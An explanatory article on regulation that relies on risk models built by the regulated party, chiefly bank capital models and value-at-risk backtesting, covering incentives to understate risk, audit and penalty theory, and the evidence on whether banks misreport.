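# Regulators relying on risk models supplied by the regulated party

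## How regulation by the regulated party's own model works

A self-supplied model is a risk model built by the party whose treatment depends on its output. Regulators rely on such models in banking, nuclear licensing, car certification and carbon offset crediting. The weakness is that the party gains when its model makes the risk look small. Defenders of the arrangement think the alternatives are worse.

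Suppose a bank lends €10 million to a company without collateral. If the company fails, regulators want the bank's shareholders to bear the loss before its depositors or taxpayers do, so they set a capital requirement, a minimum amount of loss-absorbing funding proportional to the loan's measured risk. The requirement depends heavily on the company's probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that it defaults within a year. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank can estimate the PD itself if its supervisor permits it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international banking standards, retains this option in its chapter on the *IRB approach*, in force since January 2023.

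Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, calculate how the estimated probability of default (PD) affects the capital a bank needs. At a PD of 0.38%, the median in their data on German corporate loans, the bank needs capital of 5.19% of the loan, or €519,000. If it estimates the same borrower's PD at 0.49%, it needs 5.85%, or €585,000. A difference of 0.11 percentage points in a quantity that nobody can observe directly therefore changes the requirement by €66,000, which matters to banks because they tend to regard shareholders' money as more expensive than borrowed money.

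A lower requirement does not by itself indicate anything improper. If the true PD is 0.38%, €519,000 is the requirement the regulator wanted. Behn and colleagues also point out that the rules' designers intended banks that use their own models to need slightly less capital on average, to compensate for the cost of building the models.

### The common sequence

The regulator first sets a threshold or a formula. In banking, the formula converts the PD and a few other inputs into a risk weight. For the loan above, the weight is 65% at the lower PD and 73% at the higher one. The bank's capital must be at least 8% of the risk-weighted amount.

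The firm then builds the model. Many banks run more than 100 such models, with thousands of parameters. For corporate loans, the main input is the borrower's accounts, but a model may also use judgements about things like the quality of the borrower's management.

A reviewer then examines the model. German banks that wanted to use their own models after 2007 had to get their supervisor's approval one loan portfolio at a time and show that they had already used each model internally for at least three years. In other industries, the reviewer may be a panel of peers or an auditor.

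Once the supervisor approves the model, the model's figures set the capital requirement for every loan in the portfolio, old and new. The supervisor does not review each loan individually.

Later outcomes may not be enough to test the model. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* requires banks to compare default rates with their estimated probabilities of default (PDs) for each grade at least once a year, and to raise the estimates if defaults keep running higher. But among 1,000 borrowers, a PD of 0.38% implies about four defaults a year and a PD of 0.49% about five. Chance alone moves the count by more than that, so a bank needs a great many borrowers or years of data to detect a difference that changed its capital by an eighth. Models can be even harder to test outside banking, where defaults do at least occur. Severe reactor accidents are too rare to check a forecast of their frequency,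 and nobody can observe what would have happened to a forest without a carbon project.

The division of labour differs by industry:

- **Banking.** The bank writes the models that estimate PD and, under the advanced version of the rules, further inputs such as the share of a loan it would lose in a default. The Basel Committee writes the formula that uses those inputs, and the national supervisor approves the models.
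- **Nuclear licensing.** An applicant for a United States reactor licence writes the safety analysis, including a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines accident sequences and failure rates into an estimated accident frequency. If peer reviewers have checked the PRA against accepted standards, staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can forgo an in-depth review and concentrate on key assumptions and on the reviewers' concerns, according to the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022).
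- **Vehicle certification.** The carmaker tests its own prototypes in a laboratory, or pays a testing service to do so, and supplies the figures for weight and drag that set the load on the test rig. The certifying authority reviews the results and repeats or witnesses some of the tests.
- **Carbon crediting.** The project's developer writes the baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project, following a method that a crediting body has accepted. An auditor whom the developer pays checks the work, and the crediting body issues credits for the difference between the baseline and the emissions measured afterwards.

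Vehicle certification is the loosest fit of the four, since there a laboratory test, rather than a calculation, stands in for the road.

### Why regulators accept it

Fixed rules are crude, and people game them too. Under the first Basel agreement, of 1988, bank assets fell into a handful of categories, and a loan to a solid company needed as much capital as a loan to a shaky one. Because shaky companies pay more interest, a bank could earn more on the same capital by lending to worse borrowers within a category, nearly the opposite of what the regulators intended. In *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001), the Basel Committee proposed letting banks use their own ratings, arguing that requirements would follow the actual drivers of loss more closely and that banks would have a motive to keep improving their risk management. The second argument makes better models a goal of the policy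 as well as a condition for it to work.

Firms also know more than regulators do. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish between prescribing the technology a firm uses, setting the results it must reach, and requiring it to plan for the hazard itself. They conclude that mandatory planning can work well where firms differ a lot and regulators have trouble monitoring results. In one of their cases, meat processing in the United States, inspectors examined carcasses by sight and smell, which misses most microbes. From 1996 the Department of Agriculture required each plant to work out where contamination could enter, choose its own limits at those points and keep records. Plants did not need approval in advance. A food-safety plan is less than a full risk model, but the regulator delegates in the same way. Bamberger (2006), in *Regulation as Delegation*, adds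 that uniform rules about risk tend to fail because they either list particular behaviours and miss others that matter more, or are so general ("Reduce risk 25 percent") that they mean nothing.

The last reason for delegating is limited staff. Coglianese and Lazer expect delegation to ease the strain on thin enforcement budgets, and it probably does compared with having inspectors write a rule for every firm. But reviewing the models still takes staff. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied applied to use their own models, yet supervisors could not examine all the models at once and took them roughly in the order they arrived.

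Delegation looks most attractive where the regulator cannot easily monitor results, but that is also where the regulator will find it hardest to notice that a model is wrong. Advocates of delegation don't always address this difficulty.

### Discretion, gaming and falsification

The rules always leave some choices of data, method and assumption to a model's author, such as which past years to include or how much weight to give a loan officer's opinion. These choices are called modelling discretion, and two competent, honest teams will make them differently.

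A model's author can also choose among allowed assumptions to get a favourable result, without using false data. This is called permissible-assumption gaming. Falsification means supplying false data or concealing how a system behaves, as when a carmaker writes software that recognises the laboratory test and cleans the exhaust only then. The distinction matters for assigning blame and for choosing a check that is likely to help. Behn and colleagues strongly criticise the banks in their data but say expressly that their paper is not about outright fraud.

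The line between gaming and falsification is not always clear. A loan officer may know that a borrower's managers are quarrelling but leave this out of the rating. Every number in the file is then true, but the estimated probability of default is too low, and a supervisor has little chance of seeing what is missing. Under the Basel Committee's minimum requirements, banks must use all relevant and material information and must not move borrowers between rating systems to reduce their capital requirements. Some gaming therefore breaches the rules even though nothing is falsified, but the supervisor must still show that the bank left out something material or chose a rating system to reduce its capital requirements.

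Validation means any check of a model by someone entitled to reject it or correct its output. Banking rules also use the word for a bank's checks on itself, which count here only if the people who make them can actually reject the model. Repeating the measurements may well catch false data, but a reviewer who only checks whether each assumption is allowed will always pass a gamed model.

### Error, selection and strategy

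If a regulated party's own model turns out too optimistic, its authors may have made an honest mistake, or they may have chosen the optimistic answer because it benefited them. Another possibility is that somebody selected among cases, and the ones that went ahead were disproportionately those whose forecasts erred on the favourable side. The debate over which explanation is right has gone furthest in public construction, where a project's promoters typically supply the cost forecast that a government uses to decide whether to build.

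In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared forecast with actual costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun across all of them was 28%. They reasoned that honest errors should fall on both sides of the actual cost and shrink as forecasters gain experience. They found neither, and concluded that strategic misrepresentation, "i.e., lying", best explained the errors. They conceded that this was not final proof, which would require forecasters to say what they had intended. In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), Flyvbjerg also considered sincere optimism, which would produce the same lopsided errors, but found it hard to believe that a profession could keep deceiving itself for the 70 years the cost data cover.

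Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that lopsided errors in estimates do not prove that the estimators lied. Suppose a ministry considers three roads that will each cost 100, and honest estimators put them at 80, 100 and 120. The estimates are right on average, but the ministry builds the road with the lowest estimate, and it overruns by a quarter.

In the general version of Eliasson and Fosgerau's argument, X is a project's true payoff, Y is the forecast, and forecasts are unbiased, so the average of Y − X over all proposals is zero. If a higher Y makes a project more likely to go ahead, then the average of Y − X over the projects that do go ahead is positive, and it grows as the threshold for approval rises. Simulations with 461 Swedish road and rail proposals, in which the 100 with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios went ahead, suggest that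 the effect can be large. Eliasson and Fosgerau think there is substantial evidence that some promoters deceive, but they argue that the overruns alone can't show it.

Rail projects in the 2002 sample overran by 44.7% on average and roads by 20.4%, a difference that could reflect motive, selection or both. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that rail promoters have more reason to bias their figures because they more often have to win a vote, while much road money is allocated by formula. But tougher competition also widens the gap between forecast and outcome that selection produces, even when all the forecasts are honest.

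Selection affects bank data in a similar way. Suppose several banks estimate the same company's probability of default (PD), each with some honest error. The bank with the lowest estimate offers the best terms and wins the loan, and only its PD enters the credit register. The PDs in the register are then too low on average, even if the banks' estimates as a whole are not. To rule this out, a researcher needs a comparison that selection cannot have affected, such as two estimates for the same borrower in the same year, only one of which affects the bank's required capital.

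If banks deliberately understate risk to reduce their required capital, they should understate low PDs the most. The Basel formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in a low PD reduces required capital more than the same cut in a high one. Banks short of capital should also understate PDs more than banks with plenty. A bank that reports a borrower as safe but charges it a risky borrower's interest rate seems to know that the borrower is riskier than reported. This mismatch is good but not conclusive evidence of deliberate understatement, because a bank must stick to its approved model but can reprice a loan whenever it likes. If rigid rules cause the mismatch, it should be smaller where the rules leave banks more discretion.

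Honest error is harder to identify than Flyvbjerg and colleagues assume, because it can lean in one direction. Bamberger describes how the routines that make a firm efficient also unintentionally filter out information about risk, especially where safety interferes with the firm's main business. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel-winning economists among its leaders, badly underestimated its own risks despite having a strong incentive to get them right. A bias in the firm's favour is therefore compatible with good faith, even if it lasts for decades. But a bias that follows the slope of a capital formula from one borrower to the next is much harder to attribute to routine. Internal documents and testimony, where investigators can get them, are even better evidence of whether a bias was deliberate.

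### Kinds of evidence

The same question arises in AI research. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving that an AI system is safe relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. Such a proof is only as good as the world model, and the proposal allows an AI to write that model.

The older industries offer several kinds of evidence, each with limits. Economic theory can predict when a firm would report honestly, given what it stands to gain and how hard the regulator can punish it, but not how often those conditions hold. Comparing forecasts with later losses shows that a model was wrong, but not why. Comparing risk estimates for the same borrower under different rules gets closer to the reason. For forest projects, researchers must use similar land without a project to estimate what would have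 happened otherwise, and that estimate also depends on a model. Car emissions are easier to check because anyone with the equipment can measure them on the road. In nuclear power, the regulator has sometimes built its own model of a plant and compared it with the operator's. Official investigations come closest to showing intent, but they cover only cases that went badly enough to prompt one. When a regulator restricts or replaces the models, researchers can see how much the reported risk changes while the underlying business stays much the same.

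## What economic theory predicts about honest and dishonest models

Economists usually assume that a firm supplying its own risk model knows its true risk and may gain by hiding it. This assumption leaves out honest error, but it allows them to work out when such a firm would report its risk truthfully.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a firm can understate its risk by an amount D. Each unit saves it c now, so it gains cD. With probability q the regulator later catches the understatement and imposes a penalty F. Because the penalty comes later, the firm counts each euro of it as only d euros today. Honest reporting is the better choice only if

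*dqF* ≥ *cD*

Suppose a bank has €10 billion of loans, like the one in the opening example, and the true PD is 0.49%. It needs €585 million of capital if it reports this and €519 million if it reports 0.38%, so D is €66 million. If shareholders' money costs the bank 5% a year more than borrowed money, understating saves it €3.3 million a year. Suppose the penalty is an extra €200 million of required capital for one year, which costs €10 million at the same 5%. If the bank has a 50% chance of being penalised after a year and discounts by 10% a year, the expected penalty is €4.5 million in today's money. That is more than the saving, so the bank does better to report honestly. The costs and probabilities are invented, but the answer reverses easily. Understating would be cheaper if the chance of a penalty were below about 36%.

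| Case | Saving (cD) | Expected penalty (dqF) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | €3.3m | €4.5m | Honesty |
| Penalty comes after five years | €3.3m | €3.0m | Understating |
| Chance of detection is 30% | €3.3m | €2.7m | Understating |
| Capital costs 10% this year, 5% next year | €6.6m | €4.5m | Understating |
| Capital costs 10% in both years | €6.6m | €9.0m | Honesty |

The delay is worse than the table shows, because a bank that keeps using the optimistic model saves €3.3 million every year. Five years of these savings have a present value of €13.5 million at the outset. For a forest project, whose baseline nobody can check directly, q may be close to zero, in which case a larger F helps little.

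A bank that is short of capital is tempted to under-report its risk only if it expects the shortage to pass. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes this trade-off for banks' trading desks. By the time the regulator demands more capital, the bank may have recovered, or better markets may let it raise money more cheaply. If managers expect the shortage to last, the later penalty will hurt the bank as much as reporting honestly would now. Begley and colleagues find that banks' losses exceeded their own forecasts more often after their equity had fallen, which fits the theory.

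The inequality holds D fixed, but a bank can choose how much to understate. Suppose the chance of detection and the penalty both grow in proportion to D, reaching 50% and €10 million when D is €66 million. The expected penalty then grows with the square of D, while the saving grows in proportion to D. Understating by the full €66 million still loses money, but understating by €24 million gains the bank about €0.6 million. If c doubles and the expected penalty for each D stays the same, the most profitable understatement also doubles, to €48 million.

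On these assumptions, a small enough understatement is always profitable, and the understatement grows with the gain from it. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, likewise assumes that every bank has an incentive to misreport at least a little.

### Whom to audit

The idea that a regulator can induce honesty with occasional checks comes from the economics of crime. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider people who have done something harmful and must decide whether to report it. Someone who reports it pays r with certainty. Someone who does not is examined with probability p and, if examined, pays s. People report if r is no more than the expected penalty, ps. By setting r equal to ps, the authority deters as much harm as it would without self-reporting and no longer has to examine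 those who report. It should also set s as high as the offender's entire wealth, because a larger penalty allows fewer examinations.

With several grades of offence, the authority should examine someone who admits to grade i with probability

*pᵢ* = (*r*max − *rᵢ*) / (*s*max − *rᵢ*)

where *rᵢ* is the charge for admitting that grade, *r*max is the highest such charge and *s*max is the largest possible penalty. If the largest penalty is 100 and the highest charge is 30, the authority examines 30% of the people who report nothing, 12.5% of those who admit to an offence with a charge of 20, and nobody who admits to the worst. At these rates the worst offenders gain nothing by admitting to something milder.

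Prescott (2004), in *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation*, reaches a similar result for banks. Safe banks hold less capital than risky ones, so a risky bank that wants to cheat will pretend to be safe. The supervisor should therefore audit the banks with the least capital most intensively, which means that safe banks get the most audits.

Kaplow and Shavell's basic result depends on examinations that uncover the truth. An inspector can establish whether a factory spilled chemicals, but nobody can observe a borrower's true probability of default. Kaplow and Shavell also consider examiners who make mistakes. If examiners miss a quarter of the people who lied, the authority must examine a third more people to deter as much as before. If examiners also sometimes condemn the innocent, everyone punished for a false report is innocent, because everyone guilty has already confessed. A bank that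 made an honest forecast and then had a bad year may be punished in this way.

### Penalties after the event

Regulators can also compare a forecast with what later happens, which is called backtesting. This suits trading desks because they get results every day. Their banks report value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Supervisors raise the capital requirement if losses exceed VaR too often.

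Cuoco and Liu (2006), in *An analysis of VaR-based capital requirements*, model a bank that chooses its investments and its reported VaR together in response to the rules. They find that VaR-based capital requirements can be very effective at limiting risk. In their calculations, the threat of higher requirements later gives the bank a strong reason to comply now.

How strong the penalty needs to be depends on how much the bank dislikes risk. Cuoco and Liu assume a risk-averse bank, which a weaker penalty can deter. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, calculates that the best penalty falls as banks become more risk-averse, and concludes from the records of 17 large banks that regulators have set penalties suited to more cautious banks than the ones they supervise. Daripa and Varotto (2006), in *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Regulation of Bank Capital*, also find that penalties after the event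 may not work as intended if the regulator doesn't know how a bank's managers feel about risk. But such penalties make full use of what the bank knows about its own risk, while requirements fixed in advance do not, and Daripa and Varotto recommend combining the two.

Regulators may not detect deliberate understatement of risk even on a trading desk. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, find that a bank can easily understate VaR on purpose without breaking the rules or triggering the controls. Cuoco and Liu's favourable result therefore depends on the regulator being able to distinguish a gamed forecast from an unlucky one often enough to deter gaming.

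### When the bank cannot pay

The largest penalty is whatever the firm has left when the regulator catches it. For rare, large losses this may be nothing.

Sizova's model shows how large the penalties would have to be. A bank's investment fails with probability ω, which only the bank knows. The required capital K rises with the probability that the bank reports, and the penalty T, which the bank pays only if the investment fails, is smaller for banks that reported more risk. A bank that is indifferent to risk reports truthfully if

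*K*′(ω) = −ω*T*′(ω)

A bank that slightly understates its risk saves K′ on capital for certain, and its penalty rises by −T′ if the investment fails, which happens with probability ω. If the investment fails one time in 100, deterring the understatement therefore requires an extra €100 penalty after a failure for each euro saved on capital, but a bank whose investment has just failed may be unable to pay it.

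Colliard adds that rival risk models often agree about ordinary losses, for which data are plentiful, and disagree only about extreme ones. Suppose the models for the €10 billion portfolio differ only in how often they predict losses above €550 million. A bank that reported the low PD and holds €519 million fails before its losses can discredit its model. If it held €585 million, it would still have €35 million left when losses reached €550 million, so the threat of a penalty could still deter it from misreporting.

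A leverage limit caps a bank's borrowing regardless of how risky its assets are. Blum (2007), in *Why 'Basel II' May Need a Leverage Ratio Restriction*, argues that such a limit may be needed to make banks report their risks truthfully if supervisors have trouble identifying or punishing dishonest ones. Under the limit, shareholders have more of their own money at stake, so they gain less from gambles whose worst losses fall on others. The bank also has more left for the supervisor to take as a penalty.

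Colliard disagrees with Blum about the remedy, finding that the conclusion of Blum's model, which has two kinds of bank and two sizes of loss, doesn't carry over to a wider range of banks. If the regulator can't use penalties, the capital formula should be flatter throughout, so that a slightly lower risk estimate never saves a bank more than it costs to get that estimate past the supervisor. The safest banks then hold more capital than would be ideal and the riskiest hold less. A leverage limit flattens the formula only for the lowest risk estimates. It may also encourage riskier banks to misreport, because safe banks that hit the limit lend less, interest rates rise, and riskier banks then gain more from an optimistic model that allows them to lend more.

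If penalties are available, Colliard's best solution is for the government to rescue failing banks that had reported high risk and let those that had reported low risk fail, so that honest reporting is rewarded even in a disaster. Colliard accepts that rescues may have other undesirable effects. If governments rule out rescues, they must either require enough capital for every bank to survive until its model can be tested, or give banks that report high risk better terms than they would otherwise get.

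### Supervisors with their own interests

Most of these economic models assume that the supervisor wants banks to report their risk truthfully. In the journal version of *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, Colliard considers supervisors who must pay for their audits and who may disagree with the international body that writes the rules. Costly audits are another reason for a flatter formula, since a bank with less to gain from cheating needs less checking. A national supervisor that prefers lower capital requirements than the international rules set may be best off tolerating biased models. For example, it might care more about cheap loans to local companies than about losses that fall partly on other countries.

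*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) used Europe's creation of a central bank supervisor to test whether it matters if supervision is central or local. Banks under the central supervisor had to hold more capital against exposure to the same company than banks under local supervisors, and local supervisors had also favoured larger banks. This fits Colliard's account, although local supervisors may also have lacked staff or skill. But the central supervisor's strictness also made the banks' risk models less informative.

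### Coarse rules and precise ones

If it is too expensive to deter firms from understating their risk, the regulator can stop asking them to estimate it. *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) argues that crude limits can work better than finely tuned charges when enforcement is weak, because officials can detect violations more easily. For example, an inspector can see that a boat is out on a day when fishing is illegal, but would have to count the catch to tax it.

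A similar argument applies to capital. Suppose half of all banks need capital of 4% of their loans and half need 12%. A precise rule sets the right level for both groups if every bank reports honestly. If every risky bank claims to be safe, all banks hold 4%, as they would under a uniform 4% rule. A uniform 8% rule is wrong for every bank, but it does half as much harm if harm grows with the square of the gap between the capital a bank holds and the capital it needs. On that measure, the uniform 8% rule is better once more than half of the risky banks misreport.

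But banks change their lending in response to the rule, which this comparison leaves out. Suppose safe loans earn 1% after expected losses and risky ones earn 3%. Under a uniform 8% requirement, a bank with €8 million of capital can make €100 million of loans, and earns €1 million if they are safe and €3 million if they are risky. Under the precise rule, the same capital supports €200 million of safe loans or €67 million of risky ones, and the bank earns €2 million either way. The uniform rule therefore encourages banks to make riskier loans, as the broad categories of the first Basel agreement did. Banks' own models were meant to weaken that incentive, but the Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* notes that they also made the rules much more complex.

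A leverage limit can have the same effect. *Does a leverage ratio requirement increase bank stability?* (Kiema and Jokivuolle, 2014) shows that banks specialising in safe loans may add risky ones until the limit no longer binds them. *Le ratio de levier comme renforcement des fonds propres* (Haritchabalet, Lepetit and Spinassou) compares banks in 66 countries from 2000 to 2014 and finds less lending and more credit risk where a leverage limit applied. However, countries choose their own rules, so the limits may not have caused the difference. VoxEU's *Why supervisors should continue measuring financial risks* proposes using the leverage ratio as a warning signal for supervisors instead of a binding rule. That would remove the incentive to add risky loans, but banks would no longer have to hold the extra capital that Blum wants supervisors to be able to take.

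### Predictions that data can test

The theory is of little use where honest error would produce the same results. Besides scarce capital and a steep formula, Colliard lists lenient supervision and strong demand for loans as conditions that favour optimistic models. Loan demand is the weaker test of these two, because a boom also fills the data with good years, which can make an honest model too optimistic.

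Colliard's most distinctive prediction is that if a floor on capital requirements rises but stays below a bank's existing requirement, the bank will choose a more optimistic model, because lending has become more profitable. There would be no reason to expect this if banks' modelling errors were honest. Researchers could look for the effect using the output floor, which sets a lower limit on model-based requirements as a share of the standardised result.

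The evidence is mixed on the prediction that understatement grows with the gain. Behn and colleagues found strategic behaviour among German borrowers with low probabilities of default (PDs), where the capital formula is steepest. Plosser and Santos found larger biases for riskier borrowers in large loans shared among banks in the United States. Colliard points out that strategic reporting could explain both results. If the supervisor looks for odd PDs, a bank saves the most capital for a given distortion where the formula is steep. If the supervisor looks for odd capital figures instead, a bank has to distort a risky borrower's PD further to save the same amount of capital. A researcher therefore has to know what the supervisor checks before counting either pattern as evidence against the theory.

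## Checking forecasts against losses: value-at-risk backtesting

Supervisors backtest a bank's value-at-risk (VaR) model by counting the days on which the bank loses more than the model forecast. If the one-day 99% VaR is €10 million, the bank should lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. Regulators call such a day an exception, and an accurate model should produce two or three in a year of 250 trading days.

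Under the 1996 rules, a bank typically calculated its capital requirement by multiplying its one-day VaR by the square root of ten, to approximate a ten-day loss, and then by a factor of at least three. A VaR of €10 million meant a requirement of about €95 million, or more if the bank had too many exceptions.

### The traffic-light zones

Suppose the loss exceeds VaR with probability p each day, whatever happened on other days. The number of exceptions in 250 days then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of exactly k exceptions is

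*P*(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For an accurate model p is 1%, and the chance of four exceptions or fewer is 89.2%. If VaR is so low that the loss stays within it on only 98% of days, p is 2% and that chance falls to 43.9%. The share of days on which the loss stays within VaR is the model's coverage.

A supervisor who rejects models with more than a set number of exceptions will, by chance, reject some accurate models and accept some inaccurate ones.

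| Supervisor rejects at | Accurate model rejected | Model with 98% coverage accepted | Model with 97% coverage accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

No single limit on exceptions keeps the risks of rejecting an accurate model and accepting an inaccurate one both low, so the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) defines three zones: green, yellow and red. The yellow zone begins at five exceptions, the lowest number for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer. The red zone begins at ten, where that chance reaches 99.99%. The Committee's current standard, *Internal models approach*, keeps these boundaries but calls the middle zone amber.

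| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | 1996 multiplier | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The current rules halve both the starting multiplier and the increments added for exceptions, so five exceptions still raise the capital requirement by 13% and ten by a third. Sizova argues that the smaller increments weaken the incentive to report honestly, but they don't show that it has changed. It may have changed for other reasons, because the multiplier now applies to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days.

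In 1996 the Committee allowed a bank to avoid a yellow-zone increase by showing that its model was sound, for example by pointing out that nearly every bank's model had missed the same burst of volatility. The increase was supposed to apply if the exceptions came from a programming error or misreported positions. In the red zone the increase was automatic except after a major shift in markets, and the supervisor could also bar the bank from using the model.

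### What an understatement costs

Suppose daily trading results are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and constant volatility. The correct 99% VaR is then 2.33 standard deviations. A bank that reports 2.05 standard deviations understates its VaR by 11.7%, and its losses will stay within the reported figure on 98% of days, on average, instead of 99%.

This bank has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone in a given year. Its average multiplier, weighting the 1996 multipliers by their probabilities, is 3.32, compared with 3.05 for an honest bank, which also has unlucky years. But the understating bank applies its multiplier to a VaR that is 88.3% of the honest figure, so its expected capital requirement is 2.93 times the honest VaR, 3.8% less than the honest bank's.

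A bank that understates its VaR can still save capital, because the Basel Committee chose the multiplier increases mainly to restore the missing capital. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR has 98% coverage. If losses are normally distributed, that VaR must rise by about 14% to reach 99% coverage, and raising the multiplier from 3.00 to 3.40 has roughly the same effect on capital. An understating bank with exactly five exceptions therefore holds about as much capital as an honest bank in the green zone, and in any year with fewer exceptions it keeps the whole saving.

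Larger understatements can save even more, because the multiplier stops at four.

| True coverage | Cut in VaR | Chance of green | Chance of red | Average multiplier | Capital as a multiple of honest VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 89.2% | 0.03% | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 98% | 11.7% | 43.9% | 3.0% | 3.32 | 2.93 |
| 97% | 19.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.63 | 2.94 |
| 96% | 24.7% | 2.7% | 54.5% | 3.84 | 2.89 |
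| 95% | 29.3% | 0.5% | 80.5% | 3.94 | 2.79 |

These figures assume that the bank understates by the same proportion every day for years, and that the supervisor does nothing except apply each increase. In practice, a bank that is almost always in the red zone would probably lose permission to use its model. Even a bank in the yellow zone has to answer questions and hand over detailed data, and that burden may outweigh the value of 3.8% of its trading capital. So the example shows only that the multipliers alone don't deter understatement.

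Large losses are also more common in real markets than under a normal distribution. Under a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common model of market returns, moving from 99% to 98% coverage cuts VaR by 20% and capital by about 13%. The Committee took this problem into account when it chose the increases.

### Tests for each trading desk

The current rules test each desk as well as the whole bank, because a bank-wide count can miss a bad model on one desk if models elsewhere are cautious. A desk must use the regulator's standardised method if its losses exceed its 99% VaR more than 12 times in a year, or its 97.5% VaR more than 30 times. Both limits are generous, since an accurate model would produce about three exceptions at 99% and six at 97.5%. If a desk's 99% VaR actually covers losses on only 95% of days, it is 29% too low, assuming losses are normally distributed.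 The desk would still have a 52% chance of staying within the limit of 12, by the binomial formula.

The profit-and-loss attribution test works even when there are no large losses. Each day the bank uses a desk's own pricing systems to calculate the gain or loss on the positions the desk held the previous evening. It then repeats the calculation using the simplified valuation in its risk model. After 250 days it compares the two series. The desk passes comfortably if their rank correlation is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. It loses permission to use its model if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12.

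This test should catch a model that leaves out an important risk, since the positions will gain and lose value for reasons the model doesn't include. But both calculations use past price movements, so a bank can still pass if its model includes every risk and assumes too little future volatility.

The result of a backtest also depends on which profit figures the bank uses. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks they studied tested VaR against profits that included fees, commissions and revenue from trading during the day. Suppose a bank with a VaR of €10 million loses €10.5 million on its positions and earns €1 million in fees. Its recorded loss is €9.5 million, so no exception is counted. They also found that such figures can lead supervisors to accept faulty models. Banks must now exclude fees and count exceptions twice, once with actual results and once with the results they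 would have had if they had kept the previous day's closing positions. The higher count applies.

### Why clusters matter

If exceptions come in clusters, a bank may have none for years and then several in a fortnight. Capital that would absorb one day's loss may not absorb a run of losses. Clustering also makes the error rates above unreliable, because ten exceptions may have a single cause.

An accurate model has a 1% chance of an exception (a loss larger than VaR) on any day, including the day after another exception. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, tested this on six large US banks, using daily data from January 1998 to March 2000. Only one bank had more than three exceptions, when about five would have been normal, so a simple count would have raised few concerns. But almost all the exceptions fell between August and October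 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. At two banks, an exception was significantly more likely the day after another. Some losses were also very large, and at two banks the loss on an exception day exceeded VaR by about as much as the average VaR.

Berkowitz and O'Brien also built a simple alternative model that forecast volatility from each bank's past profits and ignored its current positions. During those three months, the alternative model's VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%. The alternative model was also less conservative on average over the whole period, so the banks could have had similar protection with less capital. The banks had no obvious gain from using models that required more capital in calm markets and reacted slowly in a crisis, so honest error is the likelier explanation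 here.

### Banks that overstated their risk

Before 2007 many banks reported too much risk. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks and found two exceptions, where accurate models would have produced 74. It estimated that the banks overstated their VaR by 19% to 79%. *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis* (Tran, Gilder and Joseph) also found a tendency to overstate VaR at seven banks between 2001 and 2014.

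Part of the apparent caution comes from the fees included in the profit figures. When banks added up their risks, they also tended to underestimate how far gains in one business offset losses in another. In *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, Manganelli (2001) suggested another cause: supervisors punish banks for a VaR that is too low but not for one that is too high.

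Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a bank that reports 10% more than its honest VaR cuts its yearly chance of leaving the green zone from 10.8% to about 1%, while its expected capital rises by about 8%. A bank with plenty of capital may well accept that increase to avoid supervisors' attention.

The best evidence for letting banks use their own risk models is that, for years, banks that did so ended up with higher capital requirements than accurate models would have produced. So banks don't always use their discretion to lower the requirement.

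### Exceptions and scarce capital

To test whether banks behave differently when capital is scarce, Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations from the financial statements of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, covering 2002 to 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should average 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The actual average was close to that, at 0.54, but it varied widely over time, from 0.09 in 2002 to 2006 to 1.52 in 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 in 2010 to 2013.

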